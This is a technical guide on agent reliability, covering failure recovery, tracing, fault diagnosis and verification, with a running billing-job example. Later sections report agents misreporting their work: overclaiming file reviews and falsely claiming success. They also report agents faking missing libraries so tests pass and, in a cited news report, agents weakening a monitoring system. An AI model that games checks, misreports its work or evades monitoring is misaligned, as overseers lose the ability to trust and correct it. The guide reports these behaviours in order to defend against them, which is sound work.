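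In the hardest test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. A LangGraph agent failed all three attempts, even with instructions on how to recover. With RAC, the agent succeeded in two of three attempts using Gemini 2.5 Flash but failed all three using the more capable GPT-5.4. Perera and colleagues attribute such declines to hallucination. Three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a reliable log doesn't guarantee that the agent will undo its actions correctly. RAC did better on easier customer-service tasks, raising success from 82% to 97% for an airline and from 90% to 100% for a retailer.

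RAC also assumes that a tool has no side effects if there is no known way to undo its actions. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because the opposite assumption would block harmless operations such as printing text, but their rule would also treat sending an email as harmless.

| In the billing job | Atomix | Cordon | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal at step 30 | Charges at once, refunds on abort | Holds the charge until the task passes its checks | Charges at once, refunds on failure |
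| Reply to the renewal gets lost | Resends with the key, if the service accepts keys | Resends only with evidence that the first attempt failed | May retry without a key |
| Email at step 34 | Holds it until commit | Holds it until the task passes its checks | Sends it at once |

Atomix suits this job best because Cordon would keep the agent from getting the reply it needs to test the code. According to Trofimov and Novikov, no current system covers all eight anomalies, and none can control how outsiders react to an effect.

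### How often agents recover

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) measures what agents do when a confirmation goes missing. The benchmark has 36 business workflows, including a subscription renewal and a database migration, and reserves 12 for the final test. Each test pairs a normal run with a run that has a single fault, using the same random seed. In the main study, the fault removed the outside service's reply after the service had completed the change. A run passed only if it reached the goal without a duplicate or missing effect, so an agent that renewed a subscription but charged for it twice failed.

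An agent that can't do a task at all will also fail it after a fault, so the benchmark counts only the pairs in which the normal run succeeded. Let *C* be 1 if the normal run in a pair succeeded and 0 otherwise, and let *F* be the same for the run with the fault. Conditional recovery is then

Σ*CF* / Σ*C*.

Of 2,880 normal runs, 2,406 succeeded, or 83.5%. When the confirmation went missing, 1,124 of those 2,406 still succeeded, which makes conditional recovery 46.7%.

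The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. A second study used two commercial models from 2026, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The table gives results by recovery method. Naive retry resends a failed call up to three times. A local journal records calls on the agent's side but can't query the service.

| Method | Recovery, small models | Runs with duplicates, small models | Recovery, commercial models |
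|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 42.8% | 53.3% | 21.5% |
| Local journal | 43.9% | 51.7% | 21.9% |
| Idempotency key on every change | 53.5% | 45.4% | 33.2% |
| Key, with every service removing duplicates | Not tested | Not tested | 97.2% |

Adding keys helped little overall because only three of the 12 test workflows used a service that recognised them. On those three, every run recovered without duplicates. Naive retry recovered 40% of the time on the subscription renewal. Three other workflows were safe for different reasons. For example, the database rejected a second migration because of a uniqueness rule. On five workflows with no protection, every run that resent the request produced a duplicate. Across all 12, the gain from keys was too uneven to be statistically significant.

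The harness computed each key from the task, the tool and the call's arguments, so a restarted process would produce the same key. Two identical calls in one task would also share a key, so if a job had to charge a customer the same amount twice, the service would suppress the second charge.

The commercial models did no better than the small ones. With naive retry, Gemini 3.8 Flash created duplicates in 66% of runs and GLM-5.2 in 51%. The study didn't include the strongest models of 2026, which may check more carefully before they retry. But no model can make a service recognise a repeated request or answer a query that its interface doesn't support.

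When the researchers changed all 12 services to remove duplicates, the same two commercial models recovered in 741 of 762 runs (97%), with no duplicates. In all 21 failures, the model returned an empty or invalid response, 17 times before making any tool call and 4 times after the service had suppressed the duplicate. The services were simulations with an ideal interface, so the 97% does not predict the recovery rate for real services.

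### Why the moment of failure matters

The same retry can be harmless or damaging depending on when the failure happens. Across all 12 workflows, naive retry recovered 78% of the time when the commercial models' requests failed before anything had changed, and none of the runs that could do the task under normal conditions produced a duplicate. It recovered 21% of the time when the change was complete but the reply was lost.

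Sah and colleagues could also interrupt four of the workflows partway through a change. The table compares the three moments on those four workflows.

| Method | Before the change | Midway | After the change, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency key on every change | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Local journal | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the state, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

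Naive retry never recovered from a call interrupted midway, because the repeated call ran into what the first attempt had left behind. For instance, Git failed because the interrupted command had left a lock file. Per-call keys didn't help either, since they prevent a repeat but don't complete or reverse a half-finished change.

Checking the state first worked for only one of the four workflows, a switch of cloud traffic to a new version of a service. The check found that the new version was already running, so the agent moved the traffic without starting another copy. In an interrupted file upload, the check couldn't detect the parts that had already arrived, so the agent uploaded them again. For the Git repository and a half-finished database migration, the agent had no suitable way to repair the existing state. Sah and colleagues added this method after the main comparison, so its results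 are exploratory.

The crash at step 27 of the billing job is this kind of midway failure. The harness should restore the snapshot from before step 25 and the matching workspace checkpoint, then repeat all three steps. It shouldn't resend the migration command or ask the agent to patch the database. If the database allows layout changes inside a transaction, running each migration command in one would be simpler, because the database would then undo a partial change by itself.

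### What tools declare about their effects

To choose a remedy, the harness needs information about what a tool does and what the service behind it supports. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for finding and calling them. An MCP server can attach four hints to each tool: whether it only reads data, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. The hints are optional, and nothing enforces them.

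Trofimov and Novikov collected the hints of 98,291 tools from the servers they could reach in the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. Servers had set the destructive hint to yes or no for 65.8% of the tools, but most of those tools were also marked as read-only, which makes the destructive hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a meaningful destructive hint, and 3.1% were marked as potentially destructive. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools using a single template, but excluding it barely changes these two percentages.

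The census recorded what servers declare without calling their tools, so it doesn't show how the tools behave. A payment tool may remove duplicates without a label for it, but a harness that reads only the labels can't use that protection.

Even if every tool were fully labeled, the labels would omit information needed for recovery. The repeat hint indicates that a second call is safe, but no standard hint indicates whether a tool accepts an idempotency key, answers status queries or can hold back an effect, or which other tool undoes its effect. Since November 2025, MCP has had an experimental feature that gives the caller an identifier for following a long task. If the reply containing that identifier is lost, the caller still can't tell whether its call took effect.

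RAC adds a label that names the undo tool. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) goes further and calls for outside services to offer operations for staging, validating and reverting changes. Until they do, the operator has to classify each tool by hand and should treat any unclassified tool as irreversible. This default will sometimes delay a harmless call, but RAC's opposite default can let an email go out.

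### Limits that no harness can overcome alone

Trofimov and Novikov derive four limits from their model, though they leave formal proofs to future work.

It may never be possible to tell whether a call to an outside service took effect. Unless the service offers an idempotency key, a status query or a lasting receipt, the harness then has no safe way to finish the job. With a payment, for example, retrying could charge the customer twice, committing could leave the charge missing, refunding could pay out money that was never collected, and aborting without a refund could leave a charge in place. Waiting avoids these risks but leaves the job unfinished.

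The system has to put conflicting irreversible requests in order before sending them, because it can't reorder their effects afterwards. If two agents have already sent a customer contradictory notices, no later step can make it as though one notice had been sent before the other agent acted.

Compensation can't undo what people have already done in response to an action. If a customer cancels another contract because of the renewal, refunding the charge won't restore that contract.

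A harness can't guarantee that irreversible effects on different services will either all happen or all not happen. If it sends the first and the second keeps failing, the job is left partly done, and the first effect can't be undone. Only services that let a caller prepare an effect and confirm it later could prevent this. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out and which didn't.

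### Irreversible actions and human approval

Because of these limits, an irreversible action should come as late as possible, after the checks on everything it depends on. If a job has several such actions, the harness should start with those most likely to fail or easiest to offset, to minimize the lasting effects of a failure.

Human approval adds a final check before an irreversible action. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes an interface for business software that requires a preview before any such action. The interface also raises the risk rating of a call that affects more than ten items or cannot be undone. If the rating is too high, it saves the exact parameters and waits for a person to approve the call. Saving the parameters matters because an agent that rewrites the request after approval might change it.

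An approval should also be narrow. Cordon limits each approval to one action on one object, for one recipient and within a set time. Without such limits, a restored run can reuse an approval. Wu, Li and colleagues made a LangGraph workflow pay an invoice twice this way. Storing the idempotency key with the approval would prevent the second payment, provided the payment service recognises keys.

A person approves a call before it is made, so the approval can't settle an unknown outcome. The person can still help afterwards by checking the payment service's dashboard or phoning its support line, which the harness may be unable to do. Zhu and colleagues list what the person needs: the request and its identifier, the effects known to have happened, the possibilities that remain, the work still to do and the actions still allowed. The operator should decide in advance what happens if the person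 doesn't reply before the renewal is due.

In the billing job, the harness would reserve the $1,200 at step 30, run the final tests, and collect the money using a key it had already logged. It would then show a person the email and the list of recipients, and send the messages after approval. If the email provider's confirmation gets lost and the provider doesn't accept keys, the harness should stop and ask a person, who can send any missing emails later. Resending them automatically could create duplicates, which nobody can take back.

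## Recording the run so that a failure can be found

A person who takes over the billing job after a lost confirmation has to work out what the agent did, in what order and based on what information. The event log that lets a new process resume the run contains the raw entries. A trace arranges them into a tree of spans, each covering one timed step such as a model call or a tool call, so that the person can work back from a wrong charge to the decision behind it.

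### What each span should hold

The span below is for the renewal at step 30, after the payment service's reply got lost.

| Field | Value at step 30 | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Run 7f3a, span 30b, first attempt | Find every record of this call |
| Parent | Span 30, which also contains the model call that chose the renewal | Go from the charge back to the decision |
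| Input | Renew customer 4417 for $1,200, due 9 March | Compare the date with the customer's record |
| Output and status | No reply, outcome unknown | Tell this call apart from one that failed |
| Time | Sent at 14:02:11, abandoned after 30 seconds | Match the call with the payment service's own records |
| Token cost | 30,000 tokens, on the model call's span | Add up what the run has cost |
| Versions | Model, instructions and harness | Check whether failures began with a change to one of them |
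| Permission decision | Allowed by the broker's rule for single renewals | Tell a permitted mistake from a breach |
| Checkpoint | Workspace after step 29, database snapshot from before step 25 | Restore the state that the agent was working from |
| Idempotency key | The key logged before the request | Ask about this charge, or resend the request safely |

The status needs a separate value for an unknown outcome, because someone who reads an ordinary error may resend the request. As with the event log, the harness should record the start of each call before making it. Many tracing libraries send a span to storage only when the step ends, so after a crash at step 27 the trace would have no span for the migration command.

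When several agents work on one job, they need a shared run identifier. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, describe an IBM system in which each agent writes its own log. Following one request therefore means joining the logs of every agent it reached. They note that passing the trace's identifiers from agent to agent would make the request easier to follow.

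### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Monitoring tools can share spans only if they agree on the names of the fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines formats for monitoring data, publishes a set of names for generative AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the name of the operation and the model's provider. It also requires the agent's name and version, the conversation's identifier and the requested model when the software has them, and an error type if the operation failed. It recommends recording token counts and the model that replied. None of the required or recommended fields for running an agent holds a permission decision, a checkpoint identifier or an idempotency key, so operators have to add and name those fields themselves.

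OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, where their status is "Development", and that they had no official release by 21 August. The names are also still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), one version replaced the field for the model's provider, and a later one changed how tools name their spans. OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep using the old names until a user opts in to the new ones, so one company's traces can contain both.

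*Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* (Fngi, 2026) warns that after such a change, a dashboard that filters on the old name can lose part of its data without reporting an error. An alarm that depends on that field would also stop working without an error. Fngi suggests converting all names to one version before storing the data, and regularly checking that the dashboards still cover as much of the data as they should.

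Adding this recording to each new agent framework also takes engineers a lot of time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes testing a team of agents that write the recording code. A program checks the resulting spans against the semantic conventions, and engineers review the work.

### Alarms, diagnosis and evidence

Operators use traces for three purposes, each with its own demands on the record.

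| Purpose | When | Fields it depends on | What ruins it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live alarm | Within seconds, while the agent is still running | Status, duration, repeated calls, running cost | Late or renamed data |
| Finding the cause | After the run has stopped | Full inputs and outputs, parents, versions, checkpoints | Missing content |
| Evidence | Weeks or months later, for example when a customer disputes a charge | Permission decisions, approvals, exact requests, idempotency keys | Gaps, or any doubt that someone edited the record |

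The same spans can serve all three purposes, but not under a single storage policy. An alarm needs a few numbers for a short time, while resolving a disputed charge may require the record of a single request from three months earlier.

### Why every step can look successful

A success code shows only that a service handled the request it received, so every span is marked as successful even after the agent misreads the column at step 12. Snowflake, a data company that sells monitoring tools, similarly warns that agents can retrieve the wrong information without any error.

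As with the misread column, the first symptom may appear several steps after the mistake. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films on two rankings. At step 12, one agent correctly retrieved a table. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, which the table listed in tenth place. At step 19, the total came out as five films instead of six. Someone who checked only the final answer and the retrieved table would see that the total was wrong and the source correct, but would still have to find the faulty comparison.

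The steps after a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang et al., 2026) calls this "downstream contamination". In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page, and its attempts to recover also went wrong. A detector that scores each step separately tends to pick one of those failed attempts instead of the click.

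### How well models diagnose a fault from a trace

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested whether language models could identify a fault from a trace alone. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, uses five applications in which several agents work together, for example to write a book or query a database. The researchers ran five tasks per application, each once without a fault and once with each of ten types of fault deliberately introduced, which gave 275 traces. They removed every marker of the fault from the traces and asked each model to rank the likely fault types.

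The best of the five models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ranked the right type first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the responsible component 31% of the time, and both type and component 22% of the time. The table shows how often the right type was among its first three guesses, a more generous measure.

| Fault | Sign in the trace | Found, out of 25 |
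|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | Error status | 24 |
| Timeout between agents | Timeout error | 23 |
| Slow tool | About 15 extra seconds | 11 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | Unexpected recipient | 10 |
| Slow reply between agents | Extra seconds, often lost in normal variation | 7 |
| Corrupted tool output | Changed content | 4 |
| Call sent to the wrong tool | Unexpected tool and result | 3 |
| Repeated call | At least three identical calls | 2 |
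| Bypassed guardrail | A "pass" for a request that breaks the rules | 1 |
| Oversized response | Much more output than usual | 0 |

The models found explicit errors easily. Every model almost always missed a bypassed guardrail, meaning a policy check that let through a request it should have blocked, because a false "pass" looks the same as a real one. More surprisingly, the model missed the repeated calls in 23 of 25 runs, even though the trace included a count of identical calls.

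Newer models might do better, since four of the five were small and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is not among the strongest models of late 2026. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was run again on the same traces, its first choice changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy barely changed. An operator who uses it to diagnose a single failed run could therefore get a different answer by running it again.

#### A shorter trace and a run to compare it with

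Half of the full traces were longer than about 108,000 tokens, and the largest had about 638,000, too many for most of the models. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a compact format that gives each span one line with its identifier, type, name, status, duration, output size, number of identical calls and a short preview of the output. In their example, this cut one span from 13,802 characters to 245.

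The compact format cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cost for all 275 runs from $16.45 to $1.91, but didn't make it clearly more accurate. Its first guess was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 21.6% with full traces, though full traces did slightly better when three guesses counted. An operator can reasonably start with the compact version and open the full spans only where something looks wrong.

Giving the model a fault-free run of the same task helped more, but only with some faults. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the first three guesses included the right fault type rose by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and by 35 for slow tools. The share didn't improve for bypassed guardrails, and it fell by 5 to 15 points for corrupted outputs across the models tested.

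An operator rarely has a fault-free run of exactly the same job for comparison. The nearest substitute is a set of earlier successful runs of similar jobs, which the harness can use to work out normal durations, output sizes and recipients. Earlier runs don't help with guardrails, so the broker has to check the request against the policy and record its decision.

### Finding the decisive step

Researchers studying failures of reasoning look for the first step that went wrong. Deng and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The usual benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed runs by teams of agents in which people marked that step. Of these, 126 average 9 steps and the other 58 average 29.

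The simplest way to find a failure is to give a model the whole transcript and ask where the run went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Larger models weren't reliably better. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long runs, so a gap of a few points between models means little.

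Other methods try to separate the source of an error from the steps that passed it on:

- Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, have a model write down how the task should go before it reads the agent's steps. It then labels how suspicious steps relate to each other, for example that one corrects another or that nothing later used its result, and discards those that could not have caused the failure.
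- Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, check the steps against a list of ten failure types, such as stopping too early or taking an action that contradicts the stated plan, and then choose among the violations.
- Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues score how unusual each step looks inside a small open model, then pass part of the suspicion back to the earlier steps that it drew on.
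- Deng and colleagues map which steps used which results, and follow the effects of each suspected error through the run.

| Work, all from 2026 | Short Who&When runs | Long Who&When runs | Newer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafi and colleagues, June | 46% | 29% | Not tested |
| Bi and colleagues, September | 25–78% | 22–34% | 28–54% on AgentErrata |
| Zheng and colleagues, October, models asked directly | 43–52% | 25–39% | Not tested |
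| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, October | 48% | 34% | 62% on CORRECT-Error, 36% and 23% on the two parts of TraceElephant |
| Deng and colleagues, October | 53% on short and long runs together | | 80% on Who&When Pro |

The 80% comes mostly from an easier benchmark. Simply asking a model about the whole run scored 68% to 72% on Who&When Pro, whose creators inserted the errors, but 15% to 18% on the original Who&When. Inserted errors may stand out more than those an agent makes itself, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to real failures.

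The marked answers are also questionable. Bi and colleagues point out that Who&When usually marks the first possible mistake, even though a capable agent may later correct it. For AgentErrata, they inserted faults into successful runs to make the task fail from a known cause.

An approximate answer could still help someone choose a checkpoint. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the marked step in about 70% of runs, but three steps either side covers most of a nine-step run. In a run as long as the billing job, a model's first choice will probably be wrong more often than right.

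### Replaying the run with one step changed

Calling a step decisive is a claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A person or model reading the log can only estimate that, but running the job again with the step corrected tests the claim directly. Deng and colleagues mention REFLECT and CausalFlow as systems that assess responsibility by changing steps in this way.

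For the suspected misreading at step 12, the test would go as follows:

1. Restore the workspace and conversation from after step 11 in a separate test environment with no live credentials.
2. Replace the agent's reading of the column with the correct one, and change nothing else.
3. Let the agent continue from there, with a simulated payment service and a copy of the database.
4. Check whether the renewal goes to a customer whose subscription is actually due.
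5. Repeat several times, and run the same number of replays from the same point without the correction.

The uncorrected runs are needed because the model can choose differently each time. If five corrected runs succeed and five uncorrected runs fail, that is strong evidence that the correction worked. If the correction made no difference, the chance that all five successes would be corrected runs is 1 in 252. If three of the uncorrected runs also succeed, the original failure was partly bad luck, and the correction may not have fixed much.

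Replaying a run takes more work than reading its record. At 30,000 tokens a step, ten runs from step 12 to step 40 would use about 8.7 million tokens. Recorded replies are not enough, because the simulated services have to answer requests that the original run never made. The provider may also have withdrawn the original model, which is one reason to record its version.

A failure can also have two independent causes, and then the run still fails if only one is corrected. Rafi and colleagues allow for this by defining the cause as the smallest set of steps whose correction would recover the outcome.

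A program that can detect the fault can narrow the search without model calls. Someone who knows that the dates are wrong can write a test that compares a few customers' dates with the original records, and run it on the saved checkpoints. Starting in the middle and halving the range each time, it takes about five tests to find where the fault first appeared among 30 checkpoints. This works only on checkpoints where the code is complete enough to run, and only if the fault stayed in place once it appeared.

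### Fixed rules for alarms, hypotheses for causes

A program can detect some problems by counting or comparing, and an operator shouldn't use a model call for those. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a rule-based detector, but they used simple automatic checks to confirm that each fault had left its sign in the trace. One of these checks counted the identical calls that the model mostly missed.

| Problem | Rule for the billing job | What can set it off wrongly |
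|---|---|---|
| Loop | Three calls with the same tool, arguments and result | A program that regularly checks a queue |
| Error | Any error status, or a start with no result after the time limit | A failed test that the agent is about to fix |
| Delay | A call that takes far longer than earlier calls to the same tool | A larger job than usual |
| Cost | Total tokens or spending above a set share of the budget | An unusually long but healthy run |

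One of the benchmark's traces contained 1,591 identical requests because a framework kept checking its own event queue. A loop rule without an exception for such harmless calls would have stopped the run.

Bi and colleagues' system asks a model narrow questions about particular steps, an approach between applying fixed rules and asking one open question. For example, it asks whether a tool call matches the purpose stated just before it, and it keeps the evidence for each answer. They report that GPT-5.1 diagnosed only 18% of failures correctly when they asked it about the whole run. Narrow questions also make it easier for a person to see why the system flagged a step.

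An operator should treat a model's diagnosis as a hypothesis, whatever method produced it. The diagnosis should list the spans it relies on, and a person or program should check those spans before anyone acts on it. If the diagnosis would lead to a refund, or to a rollback that discards several hours of work, a replay is worth running first. An alarm is enough reason to pause the agent before any of these checks.

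### Keeping the record safe from rollbacks and from the agent

The trace belongs in the control zone with the event log, outside the recovery boundary. If it were in the workspace, a rollback to step 10 would delete the record of steps 11 to 30, including the charge and its idempotency key. The harness should record each rollback in a new span, with the checkpoint it restored and the reason. It should also give the next attempt a new identifier that links to the abandoned attempt. Otherwise, the trace would contain two versions of step 12 with no way to tell which one led to the charge.

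The agent must not be able to change or switch off the recording. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of a system for detecting misbehaviour during routine coding tasks. Write protection for the stored log would not have been enough on its own, because an agent that can disable the recorder can hide its actions without editing the log.

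One solution is to record calls at a point that the agent can't bypass. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a relay that writes a span for every model or tool call that passes through it, including whether the call completed, failed or was denied by policy. The sandbox's network rules have to block every other route, because the relay can't record calls that bypass it. The harness has to record commands that run entirely inside the sandbox, since they don't pass through the relay.

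A log used as evidence also needs protection from tampering by people. Each entry can include a hash of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry causes a mismatch with the hash in the next one. An administrator could still change an entry and recompute all the later hashes, but this can be detected if the harness regularly copies the latest hash to an account that the administrator doesn't control.

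### Privacy and storage

The most useful fields for diagnosis are also the most sensitive. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data, and lets software filter or shorten them. Under the agent conventions, message content is not recorded unless the operator turns it on. With that default, the trace of the misread column would show a series of successful calls and nothing about the column.

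A reasonable compromise is to keep the content in a separate store with tighter access and an earlier deletion date, and put only a reference to it in the span. Passwords and tokens should never reach either store. That is easier to ensure if the broker adds them after the harness has written its record.

Traces also take up a lot of space. Each model call resends the conversation so far, so saving the complete input every time stores the first message 40 times in a 40-step job. At 30,000 tokens a step, each run produces roughly 5 MB of text, or 5 GB a day at a thousand runs a day. Saving each message once and listing which ones each call used would avoid most of this repetition.

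Snowflake says that some teams keep only a sample of their traces because of the cost, which leaves gaps when they need to investigate. Sampling at the start of a run is riskiest, because nobody knows yet which runs will fail. It is safer to decide after the run ends, keeping everything from failed runs and deleting data from successful ones, starting with message content. For every run that moved money or contacted a customer, the operator should keep the request, the permission decision and the idempotency key for as long as someone could dispute the result.

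## Checking each step and the finished work

A trace helps only after someone notices that a run went wrong. Until then, every new checkpoint also saves the mistake, as with the misread column in the billing job.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that the main obstacle in long runs is agents' failure to notice their first error, rather than how often they err. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run in which any step can introduce an error, and finds that long-run survival depends mainly on how often the system detects errors and recovers. It also cites results for an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

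### Six kinds of check

The table lists the checks roughly from narrowest to broadest. Broader checks aren't always more reliable, because a program that reads a database gives the same answer every time, while a model or a tired person may not.

| Check | In the billing job | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code or success status | The migration command returned 0, the code for success | A command that did the wrong thing without an error |
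| Postcondition (a fact that must hold if the step succeeded), read from the real system | The payment service lists exactly one $1,200 charge for the customer | Damage elsewhere |
| Comparison of state before and after | The migration changed only the date columns, and the number of customers is the same | Wrong values in a place that was meant to change |
| Tests and invariants (facts that must always hold) | Five customers' renewal dates match their signed contracts | Anything nobody wrote a test for |
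| A second model's judgement | A model reads the code changes and looks for wrong assumptions | Errors that leave no sign in the text it reads |
| A person | A billing manager reads the email and the list of recipients | Details buried in long records |

A postcondition has to cover everything the step was meant to achieve. In the invoice example from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026), checking that a row exists isn't enough, because an interrupted call may have created the row without the amount. Besides pass and fail, the check needs an "unknown" result for when a service doesn't yet show a recent change.

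Their system puts a small program between the agent and its tools. After an ambiguous reply, the program reads the real state before it repeats a call. They tested it in a simulator on two tasks: activating a customer's account with one welcome message, and recording an invoice. The simulator injected lost replies, delayed updates, partial changes and conflicts at three levels of severity. An agent using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite ran each task 25 times per level with the program and 25 times without it, for 300 runs in total. In the runs without it, the agent was told to repeat failed calls without checking first.

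At the highest level, checking raised success on the customer task from 64% to 100% and cut the share of runs with duplicated effects from 72% to 20%. On the invoice task, success was already 96% without checking, but the share of runs with duplicated effects fell from 76% to 20%. In a separate test at the middle level, agents that repeated calls blindly succeeded about 58% of the time, those that checked before retrying about 72%, and those that checked and never retried about 80%, so most of the benefit came from reading the state.

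The 100% success rate alongside 20% duplicates shows that a postcondition can be too narrow. Mansoor and colleagues' postcondition for the customer task covers the account's status and activation date, but not the number of welcome messages. The billing renewal check should therefore count the charges instead of stopping at the first one it finds.

### Why the agent's report is not a check

Agents often report work that they haven't done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 recent models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. They checked the record of tool calls and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

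In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models in the same family weren't more honest. When agents falsely claimed a full review, they missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% when they opened every file. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the jobs demanding and warn against applying the rates to all agent work.

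Agents also claim success when the work itself has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models, 1,730 of which failed. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in nearly half of the failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, it claimed success in 3% of them. Only one domain had this independent check, so the check may not be the only reason for the difference.

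When an agent reports that it is done, the harness should start the final check. The test results in the final report, like those in handoff notes, should come from the harness's own records.

### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the checks can make bad work pass, which is why they belong in the control zone. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build on their own earlier code, shows how much protection a final check needs:

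- It rebuilds the program from source code and ignores any finished program left in the workspace.
- It ends the agent's processes before calculating the score.
- It runs the agent's code under a restricted account that can't read the expected answers or write the score.
- It gives a score of zero if the build fails, if fewer tests run than expected or if time runs out, so blocking the tests doesn't help.
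- It alters some public tests, so an agent can't pass them by copying the published answers.

The final check also needs to run in a fresh sandbox that contains only the source code and officially published libraries. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes tests that passed only because the agent had made its own replacement for a missing library. Telling agents not to do this made it less common but didn't stop it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The fresh sandbox would not contain the replacement unless the agent had added it to the project's own files, so the check should also list every new file and library.

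Tests written in good faith can also repeat the code's mistake, as they did with the misread column. A test can reveal such a mistake only if its expected answers come from a separate source, such as the customers' contracts.

Sometimes the check itself fails, for example because the test machine runs out of memory. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording such a result as "indeterminate" and running the check again rather than rejecting the work. Each verdict should also include the versions of the work, the check and the environment. Otherwise, a pass from step 24 could be mistakenly applied to code that the agent changed at step 29.

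### How reliable model judges are

Many teams have a second model read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this on 2,160 customer-service runs with a known correct final database. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice, but its verdict matched the database result on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that had failed.

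Two people then labelled 120 of the runs. In 11, the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. In 55, everything was correct.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Correct runs failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0 | 40 |
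| Program that asks whether a change was expected and whether one happened | 0 | 2 |
| Comparison with the correct final database | 0 | 9 |

The stronger judge with the policy caught every forbidden change, but it also rejected most of the good work. The program made no model calls, but it needs someone to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change, and it can't tell whether an expected change has the right content. It therefore missed 29 of the 53 runs in which people judged that the agent was wrong to change data or to leave it unchanged.

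Judge models seem to rely on how a run sounds. Advani found that confident closing messages made them more likely to mark a task as complete, regardless of what the database contained. None of the five judge models tested scored above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier trained on the runs' wording scored 0.83. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that each method rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false claims using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so it is better suited to choosing runs for review than to blocking them.

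A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it sees. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, gave a 14-billion-parameter judge model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of runs with four types of hidden fault, but it flagged faultless runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model found every fault of those types and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. The test used a simulated support desk with exact rules, which makes checking easier than in most real work.

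Judges also do better when the evidence shows the result directly. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had people label 931 runs of agents operating a phone. Across six judging methods and five models, most of them working from screenshots, judges were right 76% to 91% of the time. Pairs of human labellers agreed on 88% of the runs.

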